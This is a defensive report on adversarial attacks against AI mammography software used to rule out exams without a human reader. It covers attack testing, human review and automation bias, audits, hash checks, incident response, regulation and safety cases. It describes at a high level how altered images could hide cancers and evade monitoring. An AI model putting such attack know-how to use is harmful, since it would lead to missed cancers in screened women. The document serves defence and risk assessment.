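Many vendors keep their models secret. Riveira-Martin and colleagues could not describe Transpara's architecture because it is a commercial product. A hospital can still ask the vendor to run the white-box test, or to let an independent laboratory run it under a confidentiality agreement. The hospital should choose the threshold and supply the exams, and it should get the counts for each attack as well as a summary. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* explains that a vendor must do an in-depth risk analysis to certify a medical device, so the hospital can also ask for that analysis and check whether it covers attacks that alter images.

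The hospital can run black-box tests if the vendor provides an isolated copy and permission to attack it. Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025), in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, tried three such methods on classifiers of skin images and reliably reduced their performance without access to their parameters. The copy should return the exact score, because the score can fall substantially without leaving its category on a 1-to-10 scale. A successful black-box attack proves that the product has a weakness, but the hospital learns much less from a failed one, since a better-informed attacker might succeed. The contract should require a new test whenever the vendor changes the model or the programme changes the threshold.

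Published studies of commercial screening products have tested ordinary variation but not attacks so far. Riveira-Martin and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC by machine maker, age, breast density or several other factors. But they had only 114 cancers and no data on interval cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUC between the two makers was −0.05 to 0.07. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* reports that Sarah Eskreis-Winkler and her colleagues evaluated a later version of Transpara, 1.74A, before its clinical rollout. A hospital that collects old exams for a local check like this could also use the ones with cancer in an attack test.

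## Human checks, monitoring and response to a suspected attack

A product that passes every attack test could still face an attack that the testers did not think of, so a programme that uses rule-out also needs checks while the system is in use. Suppose the programme screens 100,000 women a year and rules out 70,000 of their exams, the same share as in the Norwegian study that Yao and Chae discuss. As in the earlier estimate, 17 of those exams contain a cancer that double reading would have found. Two radiologists read each of the other 30,000 exams, so there are 60,000 readings instead of 200,000. The table shows how much of that saving each check on the low-score exams would use up.

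| Check | What it can catch | What gets past it | Extra readings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human reader for all | Cancers still visible in the image | Erased tumours, cancers the reader overlooks | 70,000 (583 hours) |
| Random re-reading of 5% | Attacks on a large share of exams | Erased tumours, most attacks on a few women | 3,500 (29 hours) |
| A second, independent AI | Noise tuned to the first product | Erased tumours, noise that transfers | 14,000 (117 hours) |
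| Referral when the AI is uncertain | Unusual images, scores near the threshold | Attacks that produce a confident low score | 14,000 (117 hours) |
| Exclusion of high-risk women | Visible cancers in those women | Cancers in everyone else | 14,000 (117 hours) |

The hours again assume 30 seconds per reading, based on Eisemann and colleagues. The GEMINI study cites an average of 59 seconds, which would nearly double the hours. The last three rows assume the check sends a tenth of the 70,000 exams back for double reading. The real share depends on how the programme sets the check, and each percentage point higher or lower adds or removes 1,400 readings.

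Only the first check ensures that a person reads every altered image. It still requires 35% fewer readings than full double reading, and two Scandinavian examples show similar reductions. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* describes how AI could remove the second reading for most mammograms in Denmark's Capital Region, where the workload fell by 33.5%. Allegretto (2022), in *AI can safely reduce breast imaging workload as third reader*, reports a possible reduction of 33.8% in Östergötland, Sweden, with no missed cancers. But a programme that chooses this check gives up rule-out and half of the readings it would have saved.

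A second AI adds no reading time for radiologists unless it disagrees with the first, and even then the extra review can be short. In GEMINI, where the software flagged exams that radiologists had passed, 63% of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less. The second product should come from a different vendor and receive its images directly from the X-ray machines, so that an intruder at one gateway can't alter both copies. Conti, Capetti and colleagues warn in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that models with different owners are difficult to combine in a clinic.

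Software alone should not rule out cancer in some women, because their risk is higher or the software works less well on their images. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 interval cancers in women who had had breast surgery or still had marker clips from a biopsy. Of the 18 earlier exams, the software gave 8 a low score and marked the right place in only 3. The sample is small, and the original screening had missed these cancers too, but the result supports sending such women's exams to radiologists.

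Exclusion also resists attack if it relies on a woman's medical history, because altering her images doesn't change that history. It would lose this advantage if the programme used image-based AI to identify high-risk women, because one altered image could then lower both the cancer score and the risk score. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American body that issues treatment and screening guidelines, now recommends image-based AI as a primary tool for finding women at increased risk.

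### The French safety-net study

In France, a second radiologist reads only the exams that the first has called normal or benign, according to the company RT Medical. Suspicious exams go straight to further tests. A 2026 study by Tourasse and colleagues investigated how much of this second reading AI could replace.

The study tested MammoScreen, a commercial product, on 55,589 exams from 42,419 women aged 50 to 74. According to the study's entry on MedPath, the images came from six radiology centres, were taken from 2015 to 2019, and had two years of follow-up data. The software classed 76.6% of the exams as low risk.

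Murphy credits the AI with 183 additional recalls, which led to 12 cancer diagnoses. But the software only analysed old images, so the human second readers probably made those recalls. If so, they found 12 cancers that the first readers had missed, and 11 of these were in exams that the software would still have sent for a second reading. Dropping the second reading of low-risk exams would have saved about 42,600 readings, or 355 hours at 30 seconds each, and lost one diagnosis. Because there were only 12 cancers, the true share of such diagnoses lost could be as high as 38%.

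The figures for interval cancers are less reassuring. RT Medical reports 0.47 per 1,000 low-risk exams and 2.16 per 1,000 others, which works out at about 20 and 28 cancers. The software separated higher-risk from lower-risk exams well, but roughly two in five of the interval cancers followed exams it had rated low-risk.

The French workflow is much harder to attack than rule-out, because a radiologist reads every exam before the score has any effect. Adding faint noise to an image can only prevent the second reading, so it can hide a cancer only if the first reader has missed it. If someone had lowered every score in the study, 11 more cancers would have gone undetected, or about 20 per 100,000 exams. The figure is 585 per 100,000 in the earlier rule-out example when someone alters every exam.

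### When the software is unsure

Referral depends on the software's estimate of how reliable its own result is. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch version, in which the AI decided an exam only when this estimate was high enough and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers used 41,469 old exams. They set the thresholds for this estimate using exams from half of the women and tested the strategy on exams from the other half.

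At the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in late 2026, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented an uncertainty-aware AI framework. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes its three zones. The rule-in zone contains reliable positive results, and the rule-out zone contains reliable negative results. In the uncertain zone, radiologists should rely on their own judgement. The table gives the reported sensitivity and negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct).

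| Reading | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With uncertainty-aware AI | 95% | 94.6% |

The opening summary of Hall's article gives the framework's sensitivity as 93% instead of 95%. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly among the three.

The improvement is large, but cancer must have been far more common in the test exams than in a screening programme, perhaps present in about half of them. Without AI, a third of the negative results were wrong. In real screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, well over 99% of negative results would be right at the same sensitivity. Hall doesn't say how many readers or exams there were, and Bahl told him that the framework needs to be tested in larger reader studies and validated in diverse screening populations.

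Uncertainty is a weak defence against a deliberate attack because the software estimates it from the same pixels as the score, so a perturbation can lower both the score and the apparent uncertainty. In the toy classifier described earlier, the attack lowers the predicted probability of cancer from 0.88 to 0.05 for an exam with cancer, leaving the classifier more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one. Referring uncertain exams is still useful for ordinary failures, such as images from an unfamiliar scanner, and it could catch an attack that only just gets an exam below the threshold.

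### Readers who follow a wrong result

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated result despite evidence against it, show that human readers often fail to catch the software's mistakes when they can see its result. Human review is therefore a less reliable safeguard than is commonly assumed.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often the radiologists chose the right category.

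| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer.

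*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a real product, Lunit's Insight MMG. Three radiologists read 758 Swedish screening exams, half of them from women with cancer. They worked in pairs and discussed suspicious exams to reach a consensus. Six weeks later they read the exams again, this time seeing the AI's scores and marks. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, as the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found the first time and found 16 they had missed.

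The AI also raised specificity from 67% to 86% and cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. But after seeing its information, the readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal and only 6 from normal to suspicious. Of the 168, 57 were of women who had cancer. An attack that lowers the AI's score for a cancer would also push readers towards calling it normal.

The study is limited because the session with AI always came second and the radiologists had no earlier images to compare. It also shows that the mix of exams matters. Other radiologists, who had originally read the same exams during ordinary screening, had a sensitivity of only 61%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became more willing to flag exams. The reverse could happen to a radiologist who reads only low-score exams, because in the example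 she would see about one cancer in every 4,100 exams.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting information from software, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found 13 cases in which a human second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly flagged. The humans missed 45 cancers in all, and the AI also missed the other 32. Adding a human reader helps less when the human and the AI tend to miss the same difficult cancers. But faint adversarial noise can hide an easy cancer from the software, and a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's score is still as likely as usual to find it.

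A human reader is therefore a strong check on faint noise only if she forms her opinion before seeing the AI's result. In GEMINI, the readers could not see that result until they had finished routine reading and arbitration. According to Conti and colleagues, MASAI's readers looked at each exam before turning on the software's marks. A programme can also mix low-score exams into the ordinary reading list without labelling them. Conti and colleagues recommend training, and software that explains its results, but neither stops the reader from seeing a wrong suggestion.

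A reader biased by the AI is still safer than no reader. In the experiment that AuntMinnie describes, readers found some of the cancers despite the AI's false reassurance. All of them would have been missed if the AI had ruled out those scans without a human reading them.

### What an audit can reveal

Random re-reading costs the least of the human checks. If radiologists re-read a random 5% of the 70,000 ruled-out exams, or 3,500 a year, the sample will contain on average 5% of the cancers in the ruled-out exams. The table applies this percentage to the earlier attack examples, in which altering 1% of exams hid 6 more cancers and altering all of them hid 585.

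| Situation | Cancers in ruled-out exams | Average number in the sample | Chance of finding four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 17 | 0.85 | 1% |
| 1% of exams altered | 23 | 1.15 | 3% |
| All exams altered | 602 | About 30 | Almost 100% |

A programme can't tell an average of 1.15 cancers in the year's sample from one of 0.85. If it investigates whenever the sample contains four or more cancers, it will have a false alarm about once in 90 years but miss the 1% attack 97% of the time. The chance of raising the alarm reaches 80% only if the attack alters about 16% of exams and hides about 93 cancers.

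Even re-reading all 70,000 exams wouldn't prove an attack. Radiologists would find 23 cancers instead of 17, which would help those 23 women, but the yearly number varies by about 4 either way through chance alone. These figures also assume that the radiologists spot every cancer. If the attacker has erased the tumours from the images, the sample will look normal.

An audit is far more sensitive if it checks image files against the hashes from the X-ray machines. An attack on 1% of exams would change about 1,000 files, nearly all from healthy women, and a 5% sample would include about 50 of them. A few mismatches would be enough to start an investigation. The check doesn't need a radiologist, so a programme with protected hashes can run it on every exam.

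Without hashes, random re-reading can expose large-scale sabotage if the cancers are still visible. It will usually miss a small attack, and an attack on one particular woman has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample. The programme should draw the sample after scoring, so that an attacker can't avoid it, and re-read the exams before sending results, so that any woman whose cancer is found benefits straight away.

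### Warning signs and their delays

Scores are available within hours, so a programme can record their distribution for each X-ray machine and compare it daily or weekly with that machine's history. A large attack would shift many scores downwards. If the attacker stopped altering each exam's images as soon as its score fell below the threshold, an unusual number of scores would collect just under it.

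Most shifts will have ordinary causes. In GEMINI, the AI flagged 14.6% of women for recall, up from 13.0% in an earlier test at the same site. The researchers suggest that natural variation or new software on the X-ray machines may explain the rise. The AI vendor had recommended recalibration before the study, but there was no time for it. An alert should therefore prompt a check of recent maintenance as well as a search for intruders.

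The rule-out rate can reveal a large attack within a day. A site with 30,000 exams a year handles about 115 each working day, and the software would normally rule out about 80, give or take 5. If someone altered every exam, it would rule out nearly 115. An attack on 1% of exams would raise the rate only from 70% to 70.3%, because the software would have ruled out most of the altered exams anyway. Over a year with 100,000 exams, that increase is about twice the variation expected from chance, and a new scanner could easily cause a bigger change.

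Programmes should calculate the rate for each site and machine separately. If someone altered all the exams from one of twenty equally busy machines, that machine's rate would rise from 70% to almost 100%, but the programme's overall rate would rise by only 1.5 percentage points.

The programme should also count the exams that never get a score. During GEMINI, the images of 4,992 women (29% of those in the study) did not reach the AI because of an old coding error that ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. This did no harm because radiologists read every exam. Under rule-out, the system must send an exam without a score to radiologists and never treat it as normal.

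Interval cancers are the slowest signal. MASAI screened its participants between April 2021 and December 2022 (ecancer), and its interval-cancer results were published on 31 January 2026 (HealthDay, 2026), three years after the last screen and almost five after the first. Individual cases appear sooner. In the study of women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, the first interval cancer was found 98 days after the negative screen.

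The totals also vary too much to expose a small attack. At the French rate for low-risk exams, 70,000 ruled-out exams would be followed by about 33 interval cancers within two years, give or take about 6 by chance. A 1% attack would hide 6 cancers, and some would be found only at the next screen.

A single case can still be informative. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, said that her team is reviewing interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. If an exam was ruled out, reviewers should also check the stored file against its hash and have it scored again. This could uncover an attack on a single woman that had not shown up in any faster signal, though only after the delay had harmed her.

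### Responding to a suspected attack

The first step is to suspend rule-out. This only adds reading time, so staff can do it on suspicion. The programme should decide beforehand who can order the suspension and what triggers it. It should also hold back any unsent normal results for low-score exams.

Radiologists then go back to reading every new exam, without seeing scores from the suspect system. In the example, full double reading would add about 2,700 readings a week, or 22 hours at 30 seconds each. A programme that has cut staff because of AI may lack the capacity for this, so it needs a prior agreement with another programme or a plan for postponing invitations. If double reading is impossible, having one radiologist read each exam is much safer than restarting rule-out early.

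Staff should preserve the evidence before anyone repairs or reinstalls a system. They need copies of the image files, scores and access logs, and of the exact model version and threshold in use at the time. They should keep the copies in storage that the usual accounts can't change. Suspect images should stay there too, marked so that nobody uses them for diagnosis.

Investigators can compare the stored images with the original files or their hashes, and score the originals on a clean copy of the same software version. If an image has changed and the original gets a higher score, someone may have tampered with it, although legitimate compression can also change a file. If the image is intact but the new score differs from the recorded one, the fault or attack is probably in the software or the results system. If the image and score both match, the cancer was probably an ordinary miss, unless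 an intruder had controlled the X-ray machine.

Radiologists should first re-read the changed images and any exam whose original now scores above the threshold, then all other exams ruled out while the intruder had access. One month of rule-out would mean about 5,800 exams, which would take 97 hours to double read. If no untouched original survives, the woman needs a new mammogram.

The programme should contact women with changed images or newly suspicious exams as soon as it identifies them, and offer each an appointment. It should delay a public announcement until screening units can answer questions, which they could not do on the day in 2018 when England announced its screening error. But it shouldn't wait for an exact count of the women affected, because re-reading may take months, and a woman who knows that her normal result is in doubt is less likely to ignore a new lump.

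Reporting to the authorities is the last step, but legal deadlines may require a first report before the re-reading is finished. The vendor also needs to know quickly, because other hospitals may be using the same product. Rule-out should stay suspended until investigators have explained the change, blocked the intruder's access and tested the repaired system.

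## What regulators require and how a safety case is built

The authorities that receive reports of attacks also set conditions that a product must meet before a hospital can use it. In the United States, these come from a binding cybersecurity law and two documents that advise manufacturers, both from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) covers devices of all kinds, and *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft on devices that use AI. The table compares them with the main European and British rules.

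| Text | Status in late 2026 | Who must act | Does it name adversarial inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: section 524B | Binding | Manufacturer | No |
| US: FDA cybersecurity guidance | Advice | Manufacturer | Not in its sections on risk and testing |
| US: FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Draft advice | Manufacturer | Yes |
| EU: Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Manufacturer | No |
| EU: AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Manufacturer | Yes |
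| UK: Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding | Manufacturer | No |
| England: DCB0129 | Binding | Manufacturer | No |
| England: DCB0160 | Binding | Hospital | No |

Only two of these texts mention adversarial inputs, and neither is binding yet on makers of screening products. Broader duties to manage foreseeable risks may cover altered images, but today no binding rule in any of the three places expressly requires manufacturers to test a product against adversarial attacks before selling it.

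### United States

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA includes devices that can connect even if their makers never intended them to, so screening software on a hospital server almost certainly qualifies.

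Anyone who applies to sell such a device must give the FDA a list of the software's components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. The applicant must also maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, and failing to do so is a prohibited act under the same law. Section 524B places no duties on hospitals.

The cybersecurity guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, explains how manufacturers can meet these duties. It recommends that they treat hospital networks as "inherently hostile" and assume that an adversary can alter data in transit. It also recommends that they describe how the product would withstand an attack that harms many patients at once, as an attack on rule-out could. But the guidance's sections on risk assessment and testing don't mention images altered to fool a classifier.

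The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers adversarial images under the name "model evasion". The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks on inputs as possible defences, and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage any resulting loss of accuracy. At a minimum, it wants a penetration test, in which authorised testers try to break in, and a fuzz test, which feeds the software malformed data.

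A product could do well in both fuzzing and penetration tests and still be vulnerable to adversarial images. Random noise hardly changed the score of the earlier toy classifier, so fuzzing with random changes would have missed the weakness. Penetration testers might get into the image archive without ever trying to lower a cancer's score. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-negative rate under attack as well as the two test reports.

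The draft also warns that users are less likely to notice a decline in performance when a device is part of a highly automated process with little human involvement. That description closely fits rule-out. Yet the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices that use the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

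The FDA has been slow to finalize its draft guidance. For fiscal 2026, it put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's list for fiscal 2027, published on 1 October 2026, makes it a top priority. The draft is marked "not for implementation", and even the final version will not be binding.

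As of late 2026, no mammography product appears to have FDA authorisation for rule-out, which means reporting exams as normal without a reader. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables*, updated in July 2026, describes software that measures breast density, marks and scores suspicious findings, helps radiologists read exams, or estimates a woman's risk. Its summary of uses doesn't include rule-out.

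The FDA's existing categories don't fit rule-out either. Its regulation on radiology triage software, which moves urgent exams up the reading list, specifies that the software "does not remove cases from a reading queue". The regulation on software that detects and characterises lesions specifies that the software doesn't replace a clinician's full review. A manufacturer of a rule-out product would probably have to request a new category through the De Novo route, and the FDA could then set special requirements for every product in that category. Attack tests and a monitoring plan would be natural requirements to include.

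Federal mammography law separately requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. Authorising the software would not remove that duty from the clinic.

### European Union

The Medical Device Regulation already puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and specify the IT protections a hospital needs to run it. The regulation doesn't mention adversarial inputs, but a notified body could reasonably ask about them, since researchers have been publishing attacks on mammogram classifiers for years.

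Europe has no separate licence for rule-out. Whether software can be used this way depends on the intended purpose that the manufacturer declares and the notified body assesses. A hospital should check that this purpose covers leaving exams unread, because evidence that software is safe when it assists a radiologist doesn't establish that it is safe without one.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against attacks including "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article doesn't specify how much image alteration a system must withstand, what attack success rate is acceptable, or how to test for either. Until technical standards supply those details, two manufacturers could claim to comply with very different evidence.

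The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, set different start dates for different kinds of system, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The start date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including breast-screening software, it is 2 August 2028. The earlier date also applies to systems that triage emergency patients, but sorting routine mammograms is a different task.

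Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes the inclusion of medical devices under the EU AI Act as settled. In March 2026, the European Parliament had voted to move the product laws in section A of the Act's first annex to section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the final law moved machinery to section B. Medical devices stayed in section A, so they face what the industry body MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* calls "parallel requirements" under the AI Act and device law.

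A second proposal, a reform of device law that the European Commission put forward on 16 December 2025, might free medical devices from the high-risk requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026). The Parliament and the member states must adopt it before it takes effect, and they don't appear to have done so by late 2026. If they did, Article 15 would no longer apply directly to screening software. Binding European rules for these products might then not mention adversarial inputs, unless the Commission wrote an equivalent requirement into device law.

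Some products may also be exempt from Article 15 for years because they were sold before its start date. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the high-risk duties apply to these systems only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A programme that buys software before August 2028 should therefore write the protections it wants into the contract.

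Once the high-risk duties apply, hospitals must follow the manufacturer's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. The Act doesn't state that a person must read every exam, so it is unclear whether it permits rule-out.

### United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 in Great Britain, which require manufacturers to show that a device is safe for its intended purpose and register it with the agency. The regulations come from European directives of the 1990s and do not specifically address attacks on AI. Since June 2025, newer rules have required manufacturers to monitor their products on the market more closely and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

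England also has two clinical safety standards for health IT, which have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the organisation that makes the system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Each organisation must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management.

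DCB0160 is unusual because it requires the hospital to argue that its own use of a system is safe. A hospital can't rely on the manufacturer's report alone, because the manufacturer doesn't know who can change files in that hospital's archive. Neither standard mentions adversarial images, but "an altered image receives a low score and no radiologist reads it" is a hazard that belongs in both hazard logs.

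A product that meets all these rules still wouldn't have permission to change the national screening programme. The withdrawn *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) describes the UK National Screening Committee as responsible for recommendations on major changes to screening. The committee advises ministers in all four UK countries, who make the decision. The committee's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) warned that adopting the wrong AI systems could increase the harms of screening. In May 2023, the UK National Screening Committee (2023) invited researchers to apply to lead a prospective evaluation.

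The committee doesn't appear to have recommended rule-out as of late 2026, and the EDITH study doesn't test it.

### How the standards fit together

Laws set broad duties, and manufacturers usually follow technical standards to meet them. Three matter most for altered images.

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A manufacturer identifies what could go wrong, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, reduces the risk, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer keeps checking those judgements against experience. AAMI 34971 is guidance on applying the same steps to machine learning. It highlights problems such as unrepresentative data and users who trust the software too much, but it doesn't replace ISO 14971 or set a minimum standard for resisting attacks.

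IEC 81001-5-1 covers security work throughout the life of health software. The developer considers who might attack and how, designs protections, tests them, and deals with weaknesses reported later. A developer can follow this process carefully and still produce a classifier that is easy to fool, because the standard doesn't limit how many cancers an attack may cause it to miss.

Suppose a security engineer finds that an intruder could alter a mammogram in the archive. Under IEC 81001-5-1, she records the weakness and considers protections such as digital signatures. The safety team then enters the consequence, a missed cancer, in the ISO 14971 risk file. If the team chooses adversarial training as a defence, it can use AAMI 34971 when assessing whether the new model misses more cancers in dense breasts. If so, both teams may need to look for another defence.

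The FDA recommends separate safety and security assessments, and points manufacturers to AAMI TIR57 and ANSI/AAMI SW96 for guidance on connecting them. It also wants manufacturers to check that a control for one kind of risk doesn't create another. If the two assessments aren't connected, both teams could easily miss altered images. A security tester may see an altered mammogram as a valid file in the correct format, and the developers who measure accuracy normally use unaltered images.

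### The probability of a deliberate act

Risk assessment under ISO 14971 normally depends on estimating the probability of harm. A manufacturer can use the failures of similar detectors to estimate how often a detector in an X-ray machine will fail. It has no comparable record of attacks on screening software, and even if it did, past attacks would be a poor guide because attackers adapt to defences.

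An attacker can also make a rare fault frequent, and adversarial noise is an extreme case of this. The FDA gives the example of a software bug that clinicians trigger only occasionally, so the risk seems acceptable. Someone who works out what causes the bug could trigger it continuously.

Guesses about the likelihood of an attack are a weak basis for a decision. In the earlier example of a programme with 100,000 women, a year-long attack on every exam hid 585 cancers. If one assessor puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 1 in 100, the expected harm is about 6 missed cancers a year. If another puts it at 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 0.06. No available data could show which assessor is closer.

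The FDA accepts in its guidance that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It recommends assessing exploitability instead, or how easily someone could make use of a weakness. Before a product goes on sale, the manufacturer can assume the worst case or justify a milder rating. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that can't estimate the probability of a harm must list the possible consequences and use those to decide which protections are needed.

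Exploitability is easier to test than likelihood, but it doesn't show whether anyone will attempt an attack. A programme with a limited budget still has to compare attacks with other dangers, and it can do so by calculating how often an attack would have to happen to cause as much harm as a known problem. In the example, ordinary rule-out missed 17 cancers a year. An attack that hid 585 cancers would cause the same average harm if it happened once every 34 years. An assessor may be able to judge whether such an attack would happen more often than that without knowing its exact probability. An attack on 1% of exams hid about 6 cancers, so it would do less harm than the ordinary misses even if it happened every year.

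Hospitals in England face the same difficulty when they fill in the hazard log, because they usually rate each hazard on a grid of severity and likelihood. For altered images, the most defensible approach is to rate the harm assuming an intruder has already reached the files, and to label any likelihood rating as a judgement.

### Turning the claim into numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. No hospital or manufacturer appears to have published a complete one for AI pre-screening. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides a general model. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and an argument explaining why that evidence is good enough:

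1. Define the system, its setting and the safety requirements that the model affects.
2. Turn those into requirements for the model that someone can test.
3. Show that the data suit those requirements.
4. Show that the developers trained the model appropriately.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Show that it remains safe once it is part of the working system.

In AMLAS, robustness largely means coping with the variation that occurs in use, such as changes in lighting for a car's camera. To cover adversarial images, the first AMLAS stage also has to consider the possibility that someone alters files on purpose.

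The claim is that altered images will not cause an unacceptable number of missed cancers. Nobody can test it until the programme defines "unacceptable". Suppose, for illustration, that the programme with 100,000 women decides an attack must not hide more than 5 cancers before staff stop it. For comparison, if a defence made the software miss another 1% of the 630 cancers that double reading would find each year, that would be about 6 more missed cancers.

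The earlier formula needs one addition, the time before staff stop the attack:

extra cancers missed = 613 × *a* × *s* × *w*/52.

As before, *a* is the share of exams altered and *s* is the chance that a cancer in an altered exam gets ruled out. The new term, *w*, is the number of weeks the attack lasts. The table shows how long an attack could continue before it hid 5 cancers.

| Chance that an altered cancer gets through | All exams altered | 10% altered | 1% altered |
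|---|---|---|---|
| 95.5%, as for erased tumours in Pittsburgh | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10% | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1% | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |

Staff who watch the rule-out rate should notice an attack on every exam within a day. An attack on 10% of exams would raise the rate from 70% to about 73%. That rise is nearly three times the variation that chance produces in a week, so staff might notice it within a few weeks. They probably wouldn't notice an attack on 1% of exams within ten months. The attack on 1% is therefore the hardest for this safety case to address, even though it hides fewer cancers each week.

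The same formula gives the second AMLAS stage a testable requirement for the model. For the programme to stay within its limit during a year-long attack on every exam, *s* could be no higher than 0.8%. To support that with 95% confidence, testers would have to attack about 370 flagged cancers without hiding any, and finding that many would take roughly 60,000 screening exams. If staff could reliably stop the attack within a month, *s* could be almost 10%, and about 30 cancers would be enough. Reliable monitoring therefore loosens the requirement on the model, but such a small test would provide very little evidence about individual cancer subtypes.

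### A worked safety case

The main claim depends on six smaller ones. The table gives the evidence that would support each, the strongest reason to doubt it, and who should accept the remaining risk.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case describes the system in use | Software version, threshold, list of exams that always go to radiologists | A later update or a higher threshold | Programme director |
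| An altered file won't reach the model unnoticed | Signatures from the X-ray machines, tests of the gateway's check | An intruder controls the machine, or acts after the check | Hospital's chief executive |
| An altered file that does reach it seldom hides a cancer | White-box attacks on the programme's own past exams | A better attack, or an erased tumour | Senior manager at the manufacturer |
| Staff would stop an attack before it hid 5 cancers | Daily rule-out rates, file audits, a timed exercise | A slow attack that leaves the files' hashes valid | Programme director |
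| Staff could find the women affected | Protected originals, a rehearsal of the response | The intruder also changed the originals | Programme director |
| The defences don't cause more harm than they prevent | Sensitivity before and after, at the same reading workload | Too few cancers to reveal a small loss | Manufacturer and programme director |

The people named are suggestions, but every remaining risk needs a named owner with the authority to stop rule-out. Each owner should take advice from a clinical safety officer. A hospital can't reasonably accept the risk from a model weakness that the manufacturer hasn't disclosed, and the manufacturer can't accept risks from a hospital's unprotected archive.

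The second sub-claim matters more than the third, because a signature check catches erased tumours as well as faint noise. If a site's X-ray machines can't sign images, its safety case has to rely on a model test that doesn't cover erased tumours and on monitoring that misses slow attacks. The site would then have good reason to keep a human reader while it replaces or adapts the machines, although a reader would protect women only against changes that leave the cancer visible.

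The third sub-claim also lacks public evidence, because nobody appears to have published an attack test on a commercial screening product. A manufacturer may have private results, but if it won't show them to the buyer, even in confidence, the safety case should record this sub-claim as unsupported. An IEC 81001-5-1 certificate can't replace those results, because it covers the manufacturer's processes and doesn't measure how many cancers an attack would hide.

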